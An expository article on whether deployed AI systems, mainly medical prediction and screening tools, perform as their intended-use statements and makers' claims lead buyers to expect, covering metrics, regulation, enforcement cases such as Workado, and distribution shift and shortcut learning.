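# Reliability with respect to intended use: checking whether deployed AI systems do what they were expected to do

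## Reliability, intended use and expected performance

Reliability with respect to intended use is the extent to which a released AI system achieves its expected performance within its intended use. The *intended use* (called the "intended purpose" in EU law) is the task, the people it is used on, the inputs, the users and the setting for which the maker says the system is suitable. The *expected performance* is the level that the maker's evidence or claims lead buyers to count on within that use. Medicine has the fullest record of how far real performance departs from that level, because medical devices carry written intended-use statements and hospitals have tested the same models at many sites.

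### What engineers mean by reliability

Engineers had defined reliability before people applied the term to AI. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, uses a definition from a 2015 electrotechnical vocabulary: an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure", over a stated time interval and in stated conditions. The interval can be in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, but anyone claiming reliability should always state the units. The conditions include the mode of operation, the stress on the item, its environment and its maintenance. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk management framework that the US standards agency is now revising, adopts the definition for AI. It describes reliability as correct operation "under the conditions of expected use" over a given period, which may be the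 system's whole lifetime.

The definition cannot separate reliable systems from unreliable ones until someone states the required performance and the conditions of use. Suppose a program screens emergency patients for blood clots in the lung. It finds 80% of the clots, but only slightly more than a quarter of its alerts are correct. A hospital that requires it to find 75% of clots will call it reliable, while one that requires half of the alerts to be correct will not, even with the same patients.

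*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also says that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence, and that the evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) argues that performance is harder to define for AI systems than for other technical systems. Industries share no standard definition of reliability, but the word means nearly the same thing for both kinds of system. Laws, standards and customers' requirements can define performance for an ordinary technical product, whereas AI developers usually measure it by running a set of tasks, and no standard metric exists.

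Robustness differs from reliability, though people often use the words interchangeably. ISO/IEC defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. A program that works well in one clinic for five years but would fail in any other is reliable in that clinic but not robust.

### Accurate, dependable, useful

Three questions tend to run together when people ask whether an AI system "works":

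- Is the model accurate on test data?
- Does the system perform as expected in use?
- Does using it achieve the purpose for which someone bought it?

Accuracy on test data is the easiest measure of performance to establish. A researcher runs a finished model on past cases with known answers and compares its outputs with those answers to find how accurate the model is on those cases.

Performance in use depends on the data feeds, the screen, the other software and the people who act on the output, as well as on the model. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a procedure that has since been replaced. The language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. The action is wrong, although no component appears to have failed when examined separately. Testing the language model alone would miss this problem.

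A system can perform as expected and still not achieve its purpose. The clot program could perform exactly as promised and save nobody if doctors had already ordered scans for the patients it flags. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) states that good statistical results do not justify concluding that a model can aid decisions. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, starts its list of seven questions with "What decision does it change?" and treats "predicts deterioration" as too vague an answer. Standards bodies have only recently taken an interest in outcomes. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a structured way to assess real-world impact.

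Engineers use "reliability" to refer to how a system performs in use. Test accuracy is one piece of evidence for it, and often the only evidence available at purchase.

### Writing the claim down

A reliability claim that someone could check has eight parts:

(task, population, inputs, users, setting, metric, threshold, period)

For the clot program, a hospital might fill them in like this.

| Part | Example |
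|---|---|
| Task | Alert a doctor to order a scan when the predicted risk of a clot is 10% or more |
| Population | Adults who arrive with chest pain or breathlessness |
| Inputs | Age, history, vital signs and first blood results from the electronic record |
| Users | Emergency doctors |
| Setting | One city hospital, day and night |
| Metric | Share of clots found |
| Threshold | At least 85% |
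| Period | Twelve months, with no change of software version |

The first five parts come from the intended use. "Threshold" here means the lowest acceptable value of the metric. The 10% risk at which the program raises an alert is a separate number, called the *alert cut-off*, and is part of the task.

Writing claims this way remedies the loose use of "validated". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that the term has no settled definition and that readers wrongly take it as a sign of approval for clinical use. Often the test behind it used whatever data were available. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) proposes its title as a name for the alternative, which is to estimate how well a model performs in its intended population and setting. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that even a good result at an outside hospital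 cannot show that a model works in general, because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. Its conclusion is more moderate than its title, since it asks for more validation studies and rejects only claims of validation that leave most of the specifics unstated.

If any part of a claim changes, it becomes a new claim, and the old evidence may not support it. Pan and colleagues apply this to the software as well, saying that the operator should record any change to the model, a prompt, a tool or a workflow and retest whatever it affects.

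### The metrics, on 1,000 patients

Suppose the hospital runs the clot program on 1,000 patients and later learns who had a clot. The program sorts patients into four levels of predicted risk. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Predicted risk | Patients | With a clot | Without a clot | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 40% | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
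| 4% | 350 | 7 | 343 | 2% |
| 1.2% | 500 | 3 | 497 | 0.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% |

With the cut-off at 10%, the program raises an alert for all 150 patients in the top two rows, 40 of whom have a clot.

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags (40 of 50, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (840 of 950, or 88%). *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct (40 of 150, or 27%). Van Calster and colleagues explain that sensitivity and specificity are calculated backward from the outcome, which nobody knows at the time of the alert, while PPV is calculated forward from the alert, the direction in which a doctor has to reason.

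*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 50 patients who have a clot with each of the 950 who do not gives 47,500 pairs. The patient with the clot has the higher predicted risk in 41,725 of these pairs, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 41,725/47,500, or 0.88.

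*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Here it is poor because every predicted risk is twice the real one. The predictions for all patients add up to 100 clots, but only 50 occurred.

A brochure could truthfully list a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 88% and an AUROC of 0.88, and a doctor on the ward would still find that most alerts are false and that a stated risk of 40% means an actual risk of 20%. Overestimated risks do harm wherever staff act on the number itself. If the hospital started treatment before the scan for any patient with a stated risk above 30%, all 100 patients in the second row would get the drug even though their actual risk is below that threshold. AUROC cannot reveal this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every risk estimate by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged,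 though even women at extreme risk of cancer would then appear safe.

One worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women whose data were not used to build it, the AUROC was 0.91 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.93), but there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. At a cut-off of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours, for a sensitivity of 95%, and 164 of the 460 benign ones, for a specificity of 64%. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* describes a recurring theme in medical AI, in which models rank patients well but produce poor probabilities, particularly in new settings.

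Whether a PPV of 27% is poor depends on how much harm or disruption a false alert causes. As Van Calster and colleagues explain, choosing a 10% cut-off means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. The clot program produces fewer than three. That may be acceptable to the hospital if the intervention is a quick scan, but probably not if it means calling in a surgeon at night. PPV also changes with the *prevalence*, the share of patients who have the disease. If sensitivity and specificity stay fixed and the number of patients with clots rises from 50 to 200 per 1,000, the PPV rises from 27% to about 63%. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the PPV from the maker's test population will hold on a ward with different patients.

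Overall accuracy, the share of all patients sorted correctly, is the least informative figure here. The program scores 88%, but a program that never raised an alert would score 95%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* points out this problem for rare conditions.

### The performance gap

The *performance gap* is the expected value of a metric minus its observed value in real use:

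gap = expected − observed

Both values must be for the same metric at the same cut-off. A maker's AUROC and a hospital's PPV, for example, can't be compared to find a gap. If the maker of the clot program reported a sensitivity of 90% and the hospital finds 80% at the same cut-off, the gap is 10 percentage points.

That figure needs an interval around it. The hospital studied 1,000 patients, but only the 50 with clots count towards sensitivity. The system detected 40 of those clots, which gives a 95% interval for its true sensitivity of about 67% to 89%. If the maker's 90% is treated as exact, the gap is between roughly 1 and 23 percentage points. With half as many patients and the same rates, the interval would run from about −1 to 29 points, and the hospital could not rule out a gap of zero. The maker's figure is also uncertain. If it came from a test with 100 clots, the interval for the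 gap would again reach just below zero, even with the hospital's original 1,000 patients.

Performing worse than the maker reported is different from falling below the hospital's threshold, which the table of the claim lists as 85%. The program probably does worse than its maker reported, but 85% lies inside the range of 67% to 89%, so the data do not yet show that it fails the hospital's requirement.

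### Why tests before release cannot settle the matter

A maker could in principle fill in all eight parts and test each claim before selling anything. Such tests are useful, but they leave the claims unsettled for three reasons, which more careful testing only partly removes. First, the tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for how people and surroundings behave in real use, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Second, the inputs change after testing. *Request For Public Comment* (2025), from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, lists shifts in clinical practice, patients, incoming data and hospital infrastructure, and treats tests on past data only as a baseline. Third, many newer systems can give different outputs for the same input. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser,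 Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, each task five times. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and turned off the deliberate randomness in the output wherever the makers allowed it, though differences in rounding and server load can still alter a result. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some attempts, so a test that runs each task once can record a success that the next user, with the same request, does not get.

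## How intended-use statements limit claims of reliability

A maker tests its product under particular conditions, and its intended-use statement describes the conditions for which it offers the product. The test results are grounds for expecting a certain level of performance if those conditions match the test conditions, but may not apply otherwise.

### Legal definitions and model cards

Under US law, a device's intended use depends on more than its label. Section 801.4 of the federal device rules, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines it as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. Officials can infer that intent from what those people say or write, how the product is designed, or how they distribute it. An advertisement or a salesperson's remark can count as evidence. A distributor who intends a different use from the maker's has to supply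 new labelling for it.

The FDA also uses a narrower term, *indications for use*, which covers the disease or condition that a device diagnoses or treats and the patients it is meant for. The intended use is the device's general purpose and includes the indications. Makers bring most new devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the old one, but its indications may differ somewhat. IDx-DR and EyeArt, two programs that look for diabetic eye disease, belong to the same FDA device class, but EyeArt's indications add a more severe grade of the disease and name two Canon cameras that are absent from IDx-DR's. A clinic that owns only one of those Canon cameras could use EyeArt within its indications but not IDx-DR, so buyers should first read the indications, which the FDA lists on a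 short form.

The EU's AI Act (2024) defines the "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This definition depends more on the provider's own words than the US one does, because it omits the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. For systems classed as high-risk, the instructions must also give the tested level of accuracy that users can expect, the metrics, and any known circumstances that could change that level. Where appropriate, they must give the performance for particular groups of people. The Act therefore puts expected performance and intended use in the same document. It sets no minimum figure, so a provider could comply by declaring a mediocre one.

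Section 801.4 has no such requirement, but the FDA can add one for a class of devices. The FDA's labelling rules for retinal screening programs, reproduced by Innolitics (2020), require a summary of clinical performance with confidence intervals and a description of the patients and clinics in the test. Makers must also warn against using the device to screen for anything beyond its indications.

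Developers had a voluntary way to state intended use before the EU legislated. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019) proposed that anyone releasing a model should publish a short document with it. One section lists the model's main intended uses, its main intended users, and uses that are out of scope. The paper models the out-of-scope list on warning labels for food and toys, and gives examples such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". Other sections report performance separately for different groups and conditions. Many developers adopted the format, but model cards are not binding. A company that builds a product on a downloaded model can advertise the product for any use until a regulator objects.

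### IDx-DR, clause by clause

IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* explains that the system produces a result during the visit, without a specialist interpreting the image. Its intended-use statement is unusually important because no eye doctor is there to catch a wrong result before it affects the patient.

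According to Innolitics's copy of the FDA's decision, the intended use of IDx-DR is for health care providers to detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. They must use one camera, the Topcon NW400. The company's announcement, carried by the University of Iowa Research Park (2018), puts the minimum age at 22. The FDA's announcement in April 2018 adds that IDx-DR should not be used on patients who have persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, or who have been diagnosed with certain retinal diseases. The FDA also excludes pregnant patients, because retinopathy can progress very fast in pregnancy.

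The evidence came from a trial whose design followed the statement closely. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. The clinics' operators took a standard training course before the study began. Specially certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a depth scan of each retina, and graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin used these to decide who had the disease. "More than mild" meant level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or swelling in the centre of the retina, in at least one eye. By that standard, 198 participants, or 23.8%, had more than mild disease.

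The researchers' preset targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. They reported a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The system could grade the images of 96.1% of participants. Both estimates beat their targets, but the evidence is stronger for specificity, because its whole interval lies above 82.5%, while the interval for sensitivity extends more than three points below 85%. The true sensitivity is probably above 85%, but the trial does not establish this.

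Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives slightly different results for the original version, 87.37% and 89.53%. The first is 173 out of 198, so both figures are probably the raw proportions, and the published ones probably include a statistical adjustment.

The table takes the clauses of the statement one at a time, along with the operators' training, which comes from the trial.

| Clause | Claim that fails if a clinic breaks it |
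|---|---|
| Detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy | That a negative result means a healthy eye. The patient may have mild retinopathy, or another disease such as glaucoma |
| Adults aged 22 or over | Sensitivity and specificity for the patient's age group. The youngest participant was 22 |
| Diagnosed diabetes | That most alerts are correct. Among people without diabetes almost every alert would be false |
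| No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | That a negative result makes the disease unlikely |
| No eye symptoms or past eye treatment | Sensitivity and specificity, since treatment can leave scars on the retina. A patient with symptoms also needs an eye doctor whatever the result |
| Not pregnant | That a negative result will hold until the next routine check |
| Topcon NW400 camera | Sensitivity, specificity and the share of gradable images |
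| Trained operators | The share of gradable images, and possibly accuracy on poor images that the system accepts |

The clause on earlier diagnoses shows how a claim can fail even if the program works as well as before. Among 1,000 patients like those in the trial, 238 have the disease. At the trial's sensitivity and specificity, the program gives about 722 of the 1,000 a negative result, and about 30 of those 722 have the disease, or one in 24. If a clinic ran it on 1,000 people who already had a diagnosis, and 600 of them (an invented figure) had more than mild disease, about 440 would get a negative result at the same sensitivity and specificity. About 77 of those 440 would have the disease, or more than one in six. A doctor who trusted a negative result as much as before would send many of those 77 home untreated.

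A similar failure can occur even when every patient, operator and camera meets the terms of the intended-use statement, because the indications don't specify a setting or a prevalence. The PPV would fall from about 75% in the trial, where 23.8% of patients had the disease, to 33% in a clinic where 5% of eligible patients have it. The FDA's labelling rule is therefore useful to buyers, because it requires the company to describe the patients and clinics in its test.

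The maker has treated the camera clause as a real limit. To pair the system with a cheaper handheld camera, it paid for a new prospective study at eight US primary care practices in 2023, which *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes. The handheld camera takes one image per eye where the NW400 protocol takes two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view, so the earlier figures might not apply to it. The maker also submitted a new software version to the FDA in 2022. Its sensitivity was nearly unchanged at 87.69% and specificity rose to 90.07%, while the share of patients with a usable result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%. The drop is small, but a clinic that screens 10,000 patients a year would have to refer or rephotograph about 117 more of them.

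A system may still work when used outside a clause of its intended-use statement. The program might perform perfectly well on 20-year-olds, but the existing evidence doesn't cover them, so a clinic that tests them would have to collect its own.

### Does this make every claim local?

Sperrin and colleagues call matching the test to the use in this way targeted validation. Contrary to common advice, a careful internal test may be enough if a hospital builds a model from a large set of its own records, for use on its own patients. Testing that model in another city would measure how well it works on patients it isn't intended for.

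*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* recommends that researchers study how much a model's performance varies from place to place, monitor it over time, and update the model when necessary, rather than look for a single conclusive test.

Taken strictly, these arguments seem to rule out too much. If performance depends on the place, then a result from one clinic applies only to that clinic, and perhaps only to the period when it was measured. The FDA could not have authorised IDx-DR for a whole country after a trial with 900 participants. Every clinic would have to run its own trial before buying a system, and most clinics are too small to do that. Even the hospital in the earlier example, which had 50 patients with clots, could not measure sensitivity to within ten points.

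But neither argument requires the target to be small. "Primary care clinics in the United States that use this camera" is a population that a researcher can sample from. If the clinics in the trial are a fair sample, the result supports a general claim about the average clinic, but it doesn't guarantee the same figure at each one. For example, if ten clinics have equal numbers of cases, and the program finds 90% of cases at eight of them and 76% at the other two, the overall sensitivity is 87.2%, the same as in the trial. The claim is true of the group, even though the program misses almost a quarter of the patients it should find at two of the clinics.

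General claims about reliability are therefore possible, but a single average is a weak one. A maker that tested its system at many sites should also report how much the results varied between sites. A small clinic can then start by expecting the average and revise that expectation as its own cases accumulate.

### Can a maker disown foreseeable use?

A practical objection to relying on intended-use statements is that makers write them. The narrower the statement, the less the maker has to test and the more failures it can blame on the customer. A company could sell a product to the public, knowing how most people will use it, and disclaim that use in the small print.

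Under US law, a disclaimer does not settle a product's intended use, because officials may also look at its design and marketing. The FDA applied this reasoning in July 2025 to WHOOP, a company that makes fitness wristbands. One feature estimated the wearer's blood pressure each day, using a model the company had trained on more than 32,000 nights of sleep data. WHOOP said the feature was for wellness, not diagnosis. In its *Warning Letter* (2025), the FDA replied that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that the disclaimers could not outweigh the design. It cited the gauge with green, yellow and orange zones, the company's phrase "medical-grade", and evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

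The letter also explains that a falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then dismiss a high reading at the doctor's office as nerves and go without treatment. That danger is the same whether the wristband is called a wellness product or a medical device.

In her commentary *WHOOP, There It Is*, medical-device consultant Karow objects that the agency's logic would turn bathroom scales into medical devices, because weight is associated with obesity. She points out that the FDA gave no details of how many people misused the feature. But she has little sympathy for the company's reliance on disclaimers, since WHOOP sold the feature in its top subscription tier, together with functions that the FDA had cleared as medical.

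The FDA eventually gave way. New guidance in January 2026 allowed companies to offer blood pressure estimates for wellness purposes only, provided they did not call them medical-grade. SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that by late June, after changes to the product and its labelling, the agency had written that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature. The modified version still estimates blood pressure, and it stays on sale without an FDA review of its accuracy. An agency can look beyond a product's label, but it can also decide how far to use that power.

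Under Section 801.4, an authorised device does not gain a new intended use solely because its maker knows that doctors use it that way. If the maker of IDx-DR learned that clinics were using it to screen pregnant patients, that knowledge alone would not add those patients to the device's intended use.

The EU's AI Act addresses this situation more directly. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of proper use, and their instructions must describe any known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A disclaimer does not exempt them from these duties. But the accuracy they declare applies to the intended purpose, so a provider could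 warn that a screening program may be unsafe for pregnant patients without ever measuring how often it fails for them.

The law therefore partly addresses responsibility and does less to address evidence. A narrow statement can be reasonable, as with the pregnancy exclusion, which has a medical reason and which a clinic can follow by asking one question. An exclusion is more suspect if staff can't apply it in practice or if it covers a large share of the people who will obviously use the product. Before buying, a clinic can count how many of last year's patients would have met every clause. If 60% would have, the maker's figures don't cover the other 40%, and the clinic needs a separate plan for them. For driverless cars, the counterpart to the intended-use statement is the operational design domain, and software can block driving outside the permitted conditions. General-purpose models are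 a harder case because their makers offer them for almost anything.

### When claims outran the evidence

Regulators have acted against companies that advertised performance their tests did not support. The clearest case is Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, because both the claimed and the tested figures are public. Workado offered the detector on its website from November 2022, and for about a year it charged $49 a month for unlimited use. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

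Workado used a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and put online, according to *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising. The students trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and named it an "academic detector". They tested it on academic and non-academic text and published the results. Workado took its accuracy figure from the academic tests and applied it to the marketing copy that its customers submitted. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

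Workado's reliability claim kept the same metric but applied it to different inputs, including text from AI programs whose output was not in the training data. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) concludes that the model could not reach 98% accuracy "for its intended purpose". The FTC determined that purpose from what the company advertised and what its users submitted. The developers' narrower purpose did not protect Workado because the company had advertised a different one.

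The FTC's announcement of the case was less precise than its complaint. It gave the product's accuracy on general text as 53% and compared it to a coin toss, but 53.2% is the sensitivity, the share of AI text that the detector caught. The figure to compare with 98.3% is the accuracy, 74.5%, so the performance gap is about 24 points, not 45. If both results came from one test with equal amounts of human and AI text, the specificity would have been about 96%. Such a detector misses nearly half of the AI text but rarely flags human text, whereas a coin toss would flag half of it. The advertised figure was false for marketing copy either way, but the kind of error would matter to a student accused of cheating.

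The final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how effective its detectors are unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or fewer than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that the model generates. Four large Texas hospitals gave the company patient data to produce the summaries. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate, and the two sides settled in September 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative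 AI advertising* reports that the company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

Neither side published a tested error rate, so it is unknown whether the real rate differed from the claim, or by how much. The company had recently announced 5.4 million summaries. At the advertised rate, fewer than 54 of them would contain a severe error, but nobody outside the company could check this without knowing which errors counted as severe and how the company looked for them. The settlement addresses this problem. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), for five years Pieces must either define any metric it advertises and explain how it calculated it, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers the product's intended purpose, its known limitations and the misuses that could make errors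 more likely.

The FTC continued to bring cases in 2026, though some involve products with hardly any performance to measure. In May it announced settlements totalling $930,000 with Cox Media Group and two smaller firms. The firms had told small businesses that an AI service listened to conversations through smart devices and used them to target local advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists at a markup. The FTC (2026) made the orders final on August 27. The buyers were businesses, and as Fleischaker (2026) describes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, the agency now applies the same standards of evidence to claims made to companies as to claims made to consumers. This matters for AI products because the buyer is often a hospital or an employer.

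Fleischaker counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. DLA Piper (2026) counts only three cases over deceptive AI marketing since April 2025, probably because it uses a narrower definition. Both counts are tiny compared with the number of AI products on sale, and most makers will never have to defend their figures to a regulator.

The FTC has also set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. It reopened the case and concluded that the complaint did not support a violation (Holland & Knight, 2026). The FTC had objected mainly to what customers could do with Rytr's tool, whereas its case against Workado concerned what the company had promised. For now, a maker in the United States runs more risk from overstating performance than from ignoring a foreseeable misuse.

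A draft policy statement that the FTC released for comment on July 1, 2026 would make it riskier for AI companies to publish no performance figures. *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2026) summarises the draft, which starts from the premise that AI companies have marketed their products, openly or by implication, as giving the best answer they can within technical limits. Steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users could then be deceptive. If the FTC adopts that view, a company's general marketing could create an expected performance that the law recognises, even if the company never named a task, metric or threshold.

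## Why a model performs differently at another hospital

A model can perform differently at another hospital even when the maker reported its tests accurately and the hospital follows the intended-use statement exactly. The cause is then often *distribution shift*, any difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. The new hospital's data may differ from the first day. A single hospital's data can also change over the years, which is known as drift.

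### What can differ

Let X stand for the inputs a model receives, such as age, blood results or an image, and Y for the outcome it predicts. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes:

- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes, but P(Y|X), the risk for a patient with given inputs, stays the same. The new hospital may treat younger patients, or own a different make of scanner.
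- *Prevalence shift*, or label shift: P(Y) changes, but P(X|Y) stays the same, so cases and non-cases look as they did before. Referral patterns can cause it, since a specialist clinic receives patients whom other doctors already suspect of having the disease. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the example of seasonal flu.
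- *Concept shift*: P(Y|X) changes. If one hospital gives preventive drugs earlier than another, fewer of its patients with the same blood results will go on to develop a clot.

Prevalence shift and concept shift overlap more than these definitions suggest. By Bayes' rule, if a disease becomes more common while cases and non-cases look the same as before, the risk for a patient with given inputs must rise too. Differences between hospitals also tend to involve more than one type of shift. For example, one laboratory may report a result for D-dimer, a blood test used in diagnosing clots, as 500 nanograms per millilitre, while another reports the same result as 0.5 micrograms per millilitre. If nobody converts the values, the inputs are a thousand times too small, and a recorded 0.5 also carries a different risk from before. Coding habits can have a similar effect. Where staff often forget to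 record old cancers, a blank history is weaker evidence that a patient never had cancer.

A fourth cause is that hospitals may define the outcome differently, which is easy to miss because it involves neither the patients nor the inputs. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of chest X-rays in one dataset were labelled "pneumonia", against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, attribute this partly to sicker patients, since most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines used on inpatients. But their labelling software also counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Formally this is a concept shift, since the same image gets a different Y, but it needs a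 different remedy. The two hospitals should agree on what counts as pneumonia and measure again before anyone changes the model.

### One model at two prevalences

The earlier examples in which PPV changed with prevalence all follow from one formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 85%, and two hospitals each run it on 2,000 patients.

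| | 20% have the condition | 5% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 400 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 340 | 85 |
| Patients without it | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| False alerts | 240 | 285 |
| PPV | 340 of 580, or 59% | 85 of 370, or 23% |

The model is the same in both columns, and it separates cases from non-cases equally well. But the share of alerts that are correct falls from 59% at the first hospital to 23% at the second. If the maker quoted 59%, the second hospital has a performance gap of 36 points, even though the software has no fault.

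The X-ray data from Zech and colleagues show a more extreme case. They trained a network at Mount Sinai and set the cut-off separately at each hospital so that the network found 95% of the pneumonia cases. PPV was 48% at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at NIH. Specificity also fell, from 43% to about 18%, so the network did perform worse at NIH. But most of the drop in PPV came from the low prevalence of pneumonia there, which would have reduced PPV to about 2% even if specificity had stayed at 43%.

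Such calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity do not change between hospitals, which requires P(X|Y) to stay the same. But a hospital with fewer cases often has milder ones, because severe cases go elsewhere. Milder disease is harder to detect, so sensitivity may fall along with prevalence.

### Shortcuts

Some models fail at a new hospital because they learned to rely on a feature that accompanies the outcome in the old hospital's training data but is not a sign of the disease. This is called *shortcut learning*. Two studies of chest X-rays made the problem widely known several years ago.

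Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai, NIH and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on Mount Sinai and NIH images together. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals combined and 0.815 (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) on images from Indiana. But the network ranked patients in Indiana about as well as patients at either of the hospitals it was trained on, so the lower figure doesn't show that it got worse when it moved. When tested on each hospital separately, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

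The AUROC of 0.931 was misleading because it came from pooling the two hospitals. Pneumonia labels were almost 30 times as common at Mount Sinai, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without looking at any images, gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network can apply that rule if it can recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. The metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the picture were a strong clue, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

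They then tested the explanation by building five training sets of 20,000 patients each, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia the same but varying the rates at the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUROC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. The rise is convincing, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for its two figures overlap.

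The risk remains even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient from emergency X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient X-rays and 32.8% in the emergency ones.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied a worse case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Early in the pandemic, several research groups had trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so a detector could use any difference between the sources to separate positives from negatives. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a detector from 408 positive images, gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They built another from two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected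 to be much more alike. Both detectors had an AUROC above 0.99 on new images from their own sources. When the researchers tested each detector on the other's test images, the AUROC fell to 0.70 for one and 0.76 for the other.

The researchers edited the images to find out what the networks were using. X-rays carry a small marker showing the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between sources. Pasting the marker from a positive image onto a negative one raised the predicted risk of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. They also pasted in 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four raised the predicted risk more.

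Different definitions of a positive case could have produced the same drop, because journals tend to print X-rays that show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

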